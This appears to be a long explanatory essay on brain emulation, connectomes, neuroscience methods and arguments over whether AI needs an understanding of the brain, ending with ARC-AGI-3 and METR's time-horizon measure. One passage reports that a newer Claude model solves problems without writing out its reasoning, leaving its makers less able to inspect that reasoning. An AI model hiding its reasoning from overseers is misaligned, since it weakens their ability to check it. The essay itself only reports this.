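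The 0.275 was the only number Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust, and the rest came from earlier work. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired every time. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, it fired in only one of 100 trials, so the result depended on the fly's wiring.

They also tested the model against living flies, using light to switch on 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. Overall, 95% of its predictions were correct, although always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87%. The 10 hits out of 11 are more impressive, because only 14 of the 106 types had any effect.

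Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% without the set of 106. At least one prediction was a discovery. Earlier research had linked a group of taste neurons to attraction to salt, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding. In living flies, the neurons did suppress feeding except when the sugar was very strong, and the model had predicted that exception too.

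Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input does nothing. In a real fly, one neuron may trigger feeding by silencing another that normally suppresses it. The model missed a neuron that probably works this way, and another that seems to rely on neuropeptides. It also cannot learn. According to Asterisk, Shiu describes the model as extremely simplified. It predicts short reflexes well, but it could not simulate a fly's normal day.

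### Virtual worms and human-sized simulations

Some worm models now include a body. OpenWorm's neurons drive a simulated body but get no feedback from it. BAAIWorm, from 2024, also simulates the worm's senses and surroundings, and reproduces its zigzag crawl. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, focuses on a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. The model's designers switched these neurons on one at a time to compare the results with Randi and colleagues' measurements. This is a harder test than producing a realistic crawl, which a model could do without working as the worm does.

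Other researchers ignore the wiring altogether. Zanichelli and colleagues describe artificial networks that learned from recordings of 284 worms and could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. These networks are useful simulations, but they needn't work anything like a worm's nervous system.

Researchers have run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips. The simulated neurons are highly simplified, and since nobody has a human connectome, their wiring can't be a copy of any real person's. These runs mostly test whether computers can handle simulations of this size. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If a human neuron took the same amount, 86 billion of them would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, or the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest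 current graphics chips. A company could buy that many chips, but it would still lack the measurements needed to set the neurons' properties.

In 2013 the neuroscientist Henry Markram secured about €1 billion from the European Union to simulate the human brain, but Asterisk reports that the project didn't meet its goals. In May 2026 the Allen Institute published estimates that emulations of a whole zebrafish or fruit fly brain could be three to eight years away, and a human one a few decades. These estimates may be too optimistic, because they come from people who work on brain emulation and Dalrymple's forecast for the much simpler worm was far too optimistic. But researchers now have tools that Dalrymple lacked, including ways to switch on single neurons while recording most of the others in the worm's head.

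### The neuroscientists and the microprocessor

Even a perfect copy of a brain might not explain how the brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, explored this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely. Three years earlier, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had presented a similar thought experiment, in which a neuropsychologist studies computers damaged by hammer blows.

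The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, tiny electronic switches. Every transistor works in the same known way, so this "connectome" was enough to simulate the chip perfectly. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and recorded every transistor as each game started up.

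*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* first applied a standard method in brain research, which is to damage one part and see what stops working, to a simulated chip running three video games. It disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. The loss of any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 1,565 made no difference. Another 186 were essential to just one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that one game happened to need during start-up when the others didn't. A careless researcher might conclude from the same results that some of them were specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

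The other methods produced similar illusions:

- Five transistors changed their activity with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as some neurons in the eye and brain respond to light. None of them directly controlled brightness.
- Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test of which regions influence others found some real links. It also missed an obvious one in *Pitfall*.
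- An analysis of all the transistors together picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but they explain little about how the chip processes information.

None of the methods revealed the organisation that engineering students learn, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form a unit that does arithmetic. Because the methods failed even with perfect data, Jonas and Kording concluded that more data alone won't explain the brain either.

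In The Economist's *Through a glass, darkly*, the machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux objects that the 6502 chip is about as different from a brain as it could be, because it does one thing at a time while a brain does many at once. He adds that neuroscience has made real progress, for example in explaining how the visual system detects lines and shapes. Jonas accepts both points. The paper also acknowledges that damaging transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Neuroscientists try to design experiments that isolate one function, though they rarely succeed completely.

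These differences are only a partial defense of the methods. The chip is smaller and more predictable than a brain, and its parts are all alike, which should have made it easier to understand. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* points out that damage in one place can disturb distant parts of a brain, so even damaging every part one at a time may not reveal what each part does. Likewise, switching on one neuron at a time shows what effect each has in that situation, which is enough to correct a model but may not explain the neuron's role.

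Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, suggests that artificial networks are a fairer test of neuroscience's methods than the 6502, because they resemble brains more closely and researchers can still observe and alter every part. Some widely used methods have already done badly on them. For decades, neuroscientists assumed that a neuron with a strong preference for one kind of stimulus was important for processing it. In artificial networks, strong preferences matter much less than this assumption implies, and sometimes go with worse performance.

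### Can a brain understand itself?

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a different argument in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on theoretical psychology, that full understanding is impossible however good the methods become. He thought of the mind as a system that classifies things, and argued that such a system must be more complex than anything it classifies. A machine that sorts objects by length, for example, must be able to respond to many different lengths, although each object has only one. If explaining something is a kind of classifying, a brain can fully explain only things simpler than itself, so it can never fully explain itself.

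One limit is the number of states a brain can have. A machine with *n* on-off switches has 2ⁿ possible states. To represent every state of another machine with *n* switches, it would need all of its own states, leaving none for anything else. So no brain can hold a complete picture of its own activity while also thinking about that picture.

But people rarely understand things in this way. Simulating the 6502 produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, yet a student can learn how the chip works from a diagram. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) requires this kind of compression, so storing a simulation of the whole system doesn't count as working out how it functions. Hayek himself accepted that people could discover the general principles on which the brain works.

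Hayek's limit also applies to a single brain, while science divides the work among many people, books and computers, which together can store and process far more. Nobody could memorise the fly's 50 million connections, but Shiu and colleagues could use a computer to find which neurons matter for cleaning the antennae. Of the 300 neurons that responded most to touch, only four could activate a key neuron in the circuit, and two of those had very little effect. A person can easily understand a circuit of that size.

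The law professor Emily Murphy, one of 12 researchers interviewed for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), doubts that any one person could understand something as complex as the brain. She sees the question as how to express what people know collectively in a form that someone can understand. This is a serious difficulty, but it does not prove that the knowledge cannot be obtained.

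### What understanding would be

Most of the 12 researchers expect that a complete understanding of the brain will never come, or at least not in their lifetimes, but they mean very different things by "complete understanding." Botond Roska points out that after explaining the circuits, researchers would still have to explain each cell, gene and protein. Peter Dayan puts the chance of leaving nothing unexplained at essentially zero, but thinks a much coarser account could be enough to make predictions in psychiatry and design treatments.

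Researchers also disagree about whether building a brain would count as understanding it. Ehud Ahissar quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he couldn't understand what he couldn't create, and thinks that building a system quickly exposes mistakes in a theory. Dileep George wants a machine that learns as flexibly and efficiently as a person, together with a detailed account of how its parts correspond to the brain's. Arjun Bharioke wouldn't be satisfied with a replica, and wants to look at a group of neurons and predict what each will do. By Bharioke's standard, the fly model has produced some understanding of feeding, but a perfect emulation wouldn't count as understanding if nobody could interpret it.

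Lindsay thinks most neuroscientists are looking for something like an algorithm, a short series of steps by which a circuit turns its inputs into outputs. Such a short description may not exist. Some researchers suspect it doesn't, for brains or for artificial networks, and propose instead describing how a network comes about, through its overall structure, what it learns to do well, and the rules by which its connections change.

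## Whether building intelligence requires understanding the brain

Neuroscientists can't yet emulate a worm's nervous system, so anyone who thinks AI must wait for neuroscience should expect a long wait. The usual argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is the only known example of human-level general intelligence.
2. Nobody can build intelligence without understanding an existing example of it.
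3. Nobody understands the human brain.

If people must understand an existing example of something before they can build it, then nobody can build a machine with human-level general intelligence, at least for now. Few people would dispute that the brain is the only known example of such intelligence, and neuroscientists readily admit that they don't fully understand it. The argument therefore depends on the claim that building requires this understanding, which people rarely defend because it sounds like common sense.

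### Evolution and aeroplanes

Evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything. Genes varied at random, and the animals that survived and bred passed theirs on. This took hundreds of millions of years, which no engineer has, but it still shows that understanding isn't necessary. Training also searches far more efficiently than evolution does. Finding out by trial and error how each of a billion parameters affects a model's score would take about a billion runs of the model. Backpropagation gets the same information with about as much computation as a few runs.

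Powered flight is a closer comparison, because people achieved it on purpose. Watching buzzards gave Wilbur Wright the idea of twisting an aeroplane's wings to keep it level. But he and his brother Orville knew little about how a bird's muscles and feathers work, and their 1903 aeroplane didn't flap its wings. They learned what they needed by measuring the lift of about 200 small model wings in a homemade wind tunnel.

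Flight shows that engineers can match an animal's ability without understanding the animal. But the Wrights did understand how lift depends on a wing's shape and angle. A defender of the argument could therefore make a weaker claim, that builders need to understand the general principle even if they can ignore the existing example. For AI, that would mean having a theory of how thinking works before building a machine that thinks.

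### Models that their makers can't explain

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is evidence against this weaker claim too. Developers understand the training procedure well but know much less about the methods a model learns from it. Anthropic's interpretability researchers write of language models on their website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally." For example, these models write grammatical sentences, although nobody programmed a grammar into them and linguists still disagree about how people produce such sentences.

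Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained models. They can read every parameter, record every artificial neuron and repeat an experiment exactly, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Even so, two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly related to safety. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models' mechanisms fully, by breaking models into components and describing how the components interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months.

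The change is partly due to urgency, so it isn't an admission that full understanding is impossible. But the details count against the idea that understanding has to come first. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic built a more capable model, and as a result its staff could learn less about the model's reasoning from what it wrote.

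Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding neural networks. Early work on an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron when they run short of neurons, which would make the concepts very hard to untangle. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that they misread the evidence and that the confusion in InceptionV1 came mostly from flaws in its design and from weak research tools. He finds that at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret when the network is given later design improvements, with no change in size or training data. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

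According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata thinks the puzzling neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share. The same article reports several sceptical replies, including those of Chris Potts of Stanford, who called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that we understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata himself says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

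Even if Cammarata is right about everything, InceptionV1 was recognising cats and cars years before anyone worked out what that neuron was doing.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

A stronger version of the argument comes from Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They think the obstacle is permanent. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning at length before answering it. In a shortened form, it runs:

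1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. No mathematical model can predict what a complex system will do accurately enough to be useful in engineering.
3. Engineers can produce human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. Therefore engineers can never produce human-level intelligence.

A "complex" system here is one whose next step depends on more than its last one or two, and whose past behaviour can't be averaged without losing important information. A die is simple, because a thousand past throws are a good guide to the next thousand. In a conversation, each speaker acts on the intentions of the moment, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that there is no stable source of adequate training data for language.

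They also argue that approximate models are bound to fail because their errors grow exponentially. If an error of one part in a million doubles at every step, after 20 steps it will be as large as the quantity being predicted.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, replies that AI researchers want a system that does what a brain does, by whatever means, rather than a copy of one. There is also no standard human brain to copy, and human ability varies widely, so a machine would only have to perform somewhere within the human range. For self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith want the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof can give, while Rapaport would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

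This reply also addresses the growing errors, which ruin a prediction of what one particular system will do but needn't stop another system from behaving equally well. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in London a year from today, but it can produce a realistic year of London weather. Similarly, people can hold conversations without being able to predict each other's next sentence.

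Rapaport adds that the book doesn't prove the impossibility it claims. Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to the proof that no program can always determine whether another will stop, but they mostly show that no known mathematics can model complex systems. They accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model but dismiss the possibility of a sufficiently powerful one, partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Somebody could have made the same argument about physics before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus.

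Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that nobody will ever predict a particular person's thoughts in detail. Their conclusion about AI also depends on the claim that only an emulation of the brain could be intelligent, which is a stronger version of the original common-sense premise.

### A proof that learning from people is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a different argument. They accept that human thought is a kind of computation, and that a computer could therefore reproduce it in principle. They then offer a proof that no engineer could find the right program in practice by learning from examples of human behaviour.

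They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has a source of perfect data. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet, to look for a program *A* within some size limit. The program has to satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, and *A* has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time.

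This seems an extremely easy target, but van Rooij and colleagues argue that no efficient method can reach it. "Efficient" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Their proof works by contradiction:

1. Take a source of data with a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts the data perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than chance.
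2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has shown that no efficient method can reliably tell which is true. (This depends on a widely believed but unproven assumption, related to P ≠ NP, that certain problems have no efficient solution.)
3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Run it on the data several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If it doesn't, there isn't one. The learning method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, which is impossible.

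Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the resources needed to learn human-like behaviour become astronomical as situations approach real-world complexity. They believe any AI system that appears in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to match people even approximately. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because joining the pieces would also be intractable.

The main reply is that the proof changes the problem. Dr. Ingenia needed a method that works on human behaviour, but the contradiction arises only if the method works on any data that a computer can generate efficiently. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that human behaviour is highly structured; human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn from such data and still fail on the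 output of a cipher designed to look random.

The same proof would rule out things that computers already do. Every step applies equally if we replace human behaviour with labels for the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. Yet neural networks learned to label those photographs years ago. The proof would even show that no machine can learn to sort pictures into bright ones and dark ones.

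Image recognition became practical partly because researchers chose networks with a suitable inductive bias, meaning a built-in tendency to learn some kinds of pattern more easily than others. A proof that human behaviour is not learnable would have to show that no inductive bias makes learning it possible. It would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

A defender might try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt a message with pen and paper, and nobody can learn to predict the result without the secret key. Guerzhoy replies that this isn't an interesting failure, since another person couldn't predict the result either. Learning may also become much easier if the data include the steps people write down along the way. He hasn't proved that human behaviour is learnable, and doesn't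 claim to have.

Even a repaired proof would have little bearing on whether machines can exceed people, because it concerns machines that behave like people. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became a better Go player than the version trained to imitate humans, though it was worse at predicting human moves. Van Rooij and colleagues say that rigorous tests show AI systems behaving qualitatively differently from people, but a system can behave differently and still perform better.

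Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that evolution, a physical process, produced organisms that use language. If no physical process can do this efficiently, then either something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth or the assumption about hard problems is wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks no method could tractably produce human-level language. Van Rooij and colleagues can accept it, though, because their theorem covers only learning from examples of behaviour, which is not how evolution worked.

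### Do brains learn on different principles?

Another objection is that brains learn by principles that deep learning lacks, and that AI will stall until neuroscientists discover them. Brains and artificial networks do learn differently. As far as anyone knows, a synapse changes mainly in response to activity and chemicals around it, whereas backpropagation sends precise error information back through the entire network. A brain also keeps learning throughout life, while developers usually stop updating a language model's parameters before they release it.

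It is less clear what these differences predict. It is reasonable to expect deep learning to need more data than people do, and so far it does. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 73 million in ten years, while large language models train on trillions, more than ten thousand times as many. AI should therefore do worst where examples are scarce and a system can't easily generate its own. Because its parameters are fixed after training, it may also do poorly at jobs that people learn gradually over months. Both predictions can be tested, but confirming them would not show whether engineers could fix these weaknesses without help from neuroscience.

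The prediction that deep learning has a permanent ceiling is much bolder. Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments seem to concern what networks can do in principle but really concern what they can learn from a feasible amount of data. A large enough network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the difficulty is finding them by training. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that human-level AI needs a model of how the world works. A network could contain such a model, but it is an open question whether it can learn one from text alone.

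To test whether deep learning has a ceiling, someone has to name in advance a task they predict it will never manage. Claiming only that AI lacks "genuine" understanding, whatever it manages to do, is not a prediction about its performance.

### What AI has taken from neuroscience

AI researchers have borrowed useful ideas from neuroscience, but very loosely. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires when its inputs pass a threshold. Modern artificial neurons descend from theirs and still leave out nearly all of the biology of real neurons.

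The design of convolutional networks, which made modern image recognition possible, came partly from experiments on cats. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual part of the brain that respond to edges at a particular angle and place, and other cells that respond to the same edge over a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with a similar arrangement in 1980. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn what a cat's ear looks like separately for each part of the image. But brains have no known way to share one set of synapses across positions like this, and later developers trained these networks with backpropagation, which didn't come from neuroscience.

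With reward-prediction errors, AI may have given neuroscience more than it received. Samuel's checkers program had adjusted its score for a position to agree with a later one. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this idea into a general method of learning, drawing on psychologists' theories of how animals learn. The method calculates an error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

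*V* is the future reward the system expects, *r* is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1 and a monkey expects no further reward after it. If the juice is a surprise, the error is 1. If the monkey fully expected it, the error is 0, and if the expected juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1. In the 1990s, neuroscientists realised that many of the brain cells that release dopamine behave much like this error. They fire more after an unexpected reward, hardly change after an expected one, and fire less when an expected reward fails to appear.

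In 1965, I. J. Good predicted that designers would need to understand more about the brain, thought, or both. He was partly right, since some knowledge of the brain helped. But the discoveries behind artificial neurons and convolutional networks predate the first connectome. Designers used them as general hints and did not need a detailed account of how any brain works.

### Where the limits of neuroscience do matter

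Ignorance about the brain is an obstacle to showing that an AI model works as a brain does. Similar behaviour is weak evidence for this, because very different processes can produce it. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of sorting a list, which can be done by many methods, any of which a brain, a computer or a system of water pipes could in principle carry out. If ten methods would explain some behaviour and each could run on ten kinds of machinery, a hundred theories fit the same observations. Bowers and colleagues expect deep networks to play an important part in modelling human vision, but they think many claims about how closely these networks correspond to people are unjustified. The variety of possible methods helps engineers, who can use any that works.

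Estimates of the brain's computing power are also very uncertain. People use them to guess how large a computer would have to be to match a person. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. If each one passes on one signal per second, and each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If a simulation has to update every synapse a thousand times a second, with ten operations per update, the total is 1.7 × 10¹⁸, or ten thousand times as many. A more detailed scenario in Zanichelli and colleagues' report on brain emulation divides each neuron into five compartments and requires about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

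Nobody knows which details of a neuron matter for thought, so nobody can say which of these figures is right. The figures are also estimates of the computing power needed to imitate the brain's machinery. A machine that does the same job differently could need far less, as a pocket calculator does for multiplication, or far more.

The limits of neuroscience matter most if engineers try to build AI by emulating a brain. In principle, they could do this without knowing how the brain thinks, by copying all its parts and connections accurately enough. But they would need to know how each kind of part behaves, and current brain models are far from capturing that. Learning is especially difficult to emulate. An emulation with fixed synapses might answer questions for a while, but it couldn't form lasting memories as a person does. To discover how synapses change, researchers would want to follow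 individual ones for hours or days in a working brain. But a connectome comes from dead tissue, so it shows each synapse at only one moment.

Emulation is therefore likely to arrive well after other kinds of advanced AI. In May 2026, the Allen Institute estimated that emulating a human brain was a few decades away, which may be optimistic. Trained systems have already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and can optimize code better than a skilled researcher. Nobody knows when such systems will match people at most intellectual tasks, but emulation would probably do so first only if progress in the rest of AI stalled for decades while brain research continued.

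Advanced AI could in turn bring emulation closer. Software already does much of the work of tracing neurons, and better AI might automate the rest and suggest better models of how neurons behave. But emulation would still have to wait for laboratories to preserve, slice and photograph the tissue. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on mice first, because scanning a brain this way destroys it, and they would need another brain if they later found they had failed to record some important molecule.

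## Whether automating tasks adds up to replacing general intelligence

Trained AI systems have gained abilities in one area after another, whereas a brain emulation, if anyone ever builds one, would have a person's whole range of abilities from the start. Many people therefore accept that AI can beat its makers at Go, code optimization and even number theory, but don't expect such successes ever to add up to a general mind.

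### Jobs, tasks and what people can't put into words

Labour economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper enters payments, reconciles accounts, chases late invoices and explains the figures to the owner, and a machine might take over one of these tasks without the others. What then happens to the job depends on the tasks that remain. Between 1995 and 2010, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000, yet banks employed slightly more tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling accounts. (Teller numbers have fallen since, as customers have moved to online banking.)

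In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used this approach to explain which work computers replace. They argued that computers take over routine tasks, which a programmer can spell out as rules, and help people with many non-routine ones. They saw little scope for computers to replace truck drivers, for example.

This limit reflects an observation by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a friend's face or ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules they follow. Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox. Denning thinks machines will never have this tacit knowledge. As long as programmers had to write down every rule, they couldn't automate a task whose rules nobody could state.

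Training removed the need to write down rules for a task. Nobody can write down how to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, but a network can learn the difference from ten thousand labeled photographs, and almost anyone can label them. Developers now need either enough examples of a task or a way to score attempts at it. That still leaves out a good deal of tacit knowledge. An experienced manager may sense that a client is about to leave, but nobody records what the manager noticed, and the client's decision may come months later.

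In 2014, Autor discussed machine learning as a possible way around the paradox. He reported that some researchers expected it to match people eventually, while others suspected it would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that a list of automated tasks differs in kind from general intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained on 29 million games of Go. A professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. The program plays better, but it needed more than 250 times as much practice, so its skill alone is weak evidence of how well it learns.

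Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Leaving out some technical details, his measure is

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)]

Generalization difficulty is how much a task differs from anything the system has prepared for. A system scores highly if it masters very unfamiliar tasks after little preparation. Nobody can calculate the full measure exactly, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. But it helps explain why someone might be unimpressed by a long list of automated tasks. If each task took its own huge supply of data, even a thousand successes would be weak evidence of how the system would do on the next one.

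New tasks keep appearing, too. Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles didn't exist in 1940. A machine that could do every job listed in 1940 but learn nothing else would be of little use to most employers today.

A related argument is that somebody has to choose the goals, divide up the work and combine the results. A company that automated each of a bookkeeper's tasks separately would still need someone to notice that a late invoice explains a gap in the accounts. Most task lists don't include choosing goals or combining results as separate items, so automating every item could leave that work undone.

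### General ability from narrow parts

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described how general ability could come from specialised systems. He imagined "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job and call on one another when necessary, somewhat like the firms in an economy. When an unfamiliar task came up, some of these services would develop a new one by gathering data, training a system for the task and testing the result.

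The collection could therefore learn new tasks even if no single part of it could. This is a good answer to the objection about fixed lists, because the list would grow. It only partly answers Chollet, because a collection that needed a million examples for each new task would still learn very inefficiently. Also, if fitting a project together requires understanding the whole project, some service must have that understanding, and that service would be much closer to a general mind than Drexler suggests.

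So far, developers have mostly taken a different route from Drexler's. They train one large model on a wide range of material, give it tools, and let it pass parts of a job to copies of itself. For example, the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem divided up the work, but they were not each a different specialist.

The objection about choosing goals also weakens as tasks get longer. If an agent writes only single functions for an online shop, a person has to plan the shop, decide which functions it needs and check that they fit together. If the agent builds the whole shop, those decisions become part of its task, and the person chooses only what the shop should sell and to whom. Somebody still sets the overall purpose, as Samuel said of his checkers program. But employees also work towards purposes that other people set, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general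 intelligence.

### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether people have general intelligence. One of them, Yann LeCun, who had long been Meta's chief AI scientist, said general intelligence doesn't exist. He thinks people are highly specialised for dealing with the physical world and each other, and seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve.

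LeCun supported this with a counting argument. Treat the optic nerve as a million fibres that are each on or off. There are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, so the number of ways to sort them into two groups is

2^(2^1,000,000)

If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each one stores 32 bits, it has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) possible settings. The possible ways to classify what it sees vastly outnumber these settings, so a brain can learn almost none of them.

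Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that people invented chess and airliners, which evolution hardly prepared them for. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He agreed that a person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said they would be hopelessly slow at most computations.

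LeCun's calculation is correct but proves very little about the range of useful tasks people can learn. Nearly all of those 2^(2^1,000,000) classifications are tables with no pattern, which no physical machine could store and nobody would want. Hassabis is right that people can learn an impressive range of the tasks that come up in practice.

Neither view supports the claim that machines differ from people in kind. If people are specialists, a machine can replace them by covering their specialities. If people are general because they could learn anything given enough time and data, the same seems to be true of trained networks, as Hassabis said. The remaining difference between people and networks is in efficiency, which researchers can measure.

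### Learning unfamiliar games

Chollet's definition led to a series of tests called ARC-AGI, which a foundation called ARC Prize now runs. The early versions were puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few grids of coloured squares. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to discover what each action does, what counts as winning and how to get there. ARC Prize confirmed that every game is solvable by having people play them.

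Models at first scored very low on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post by ddxgz, reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both models were already good at programming, so a reader in the spring of 2026 could reasonably have taken these scores as support for a difference in kind between automating tasks and general intelligence.

The gap closed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's newer model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% when the testers also let it use OpenAI's memory features, which keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

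GPT-6 Astra also learned from little play. The testers had counted the actions that about 500 members of the public took, and used the median among those who finished each level as the standard. With the memory features, Astra took fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

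This is strong evidence against the view that AI can do only the tasks its developers trained it on. It doesn't show how Astra would do on Chollet's full measure, which also accounts for built-in knowledge and earlier experience. Astra had trained on far more material than any person could read before it played the games, and a count of actions doesn't account for that training. The human players were also ordinary members of the public, not skilled puzzle solvers.

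ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim that Astra has it. Players have to work out the goal of the games, but the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike much of the world.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR tests whether AI can handle longer pieces of work. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

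1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task, usually six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

The curve has the form

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *k* is 1, the chance rises to 80% for tasks a quarter as long.

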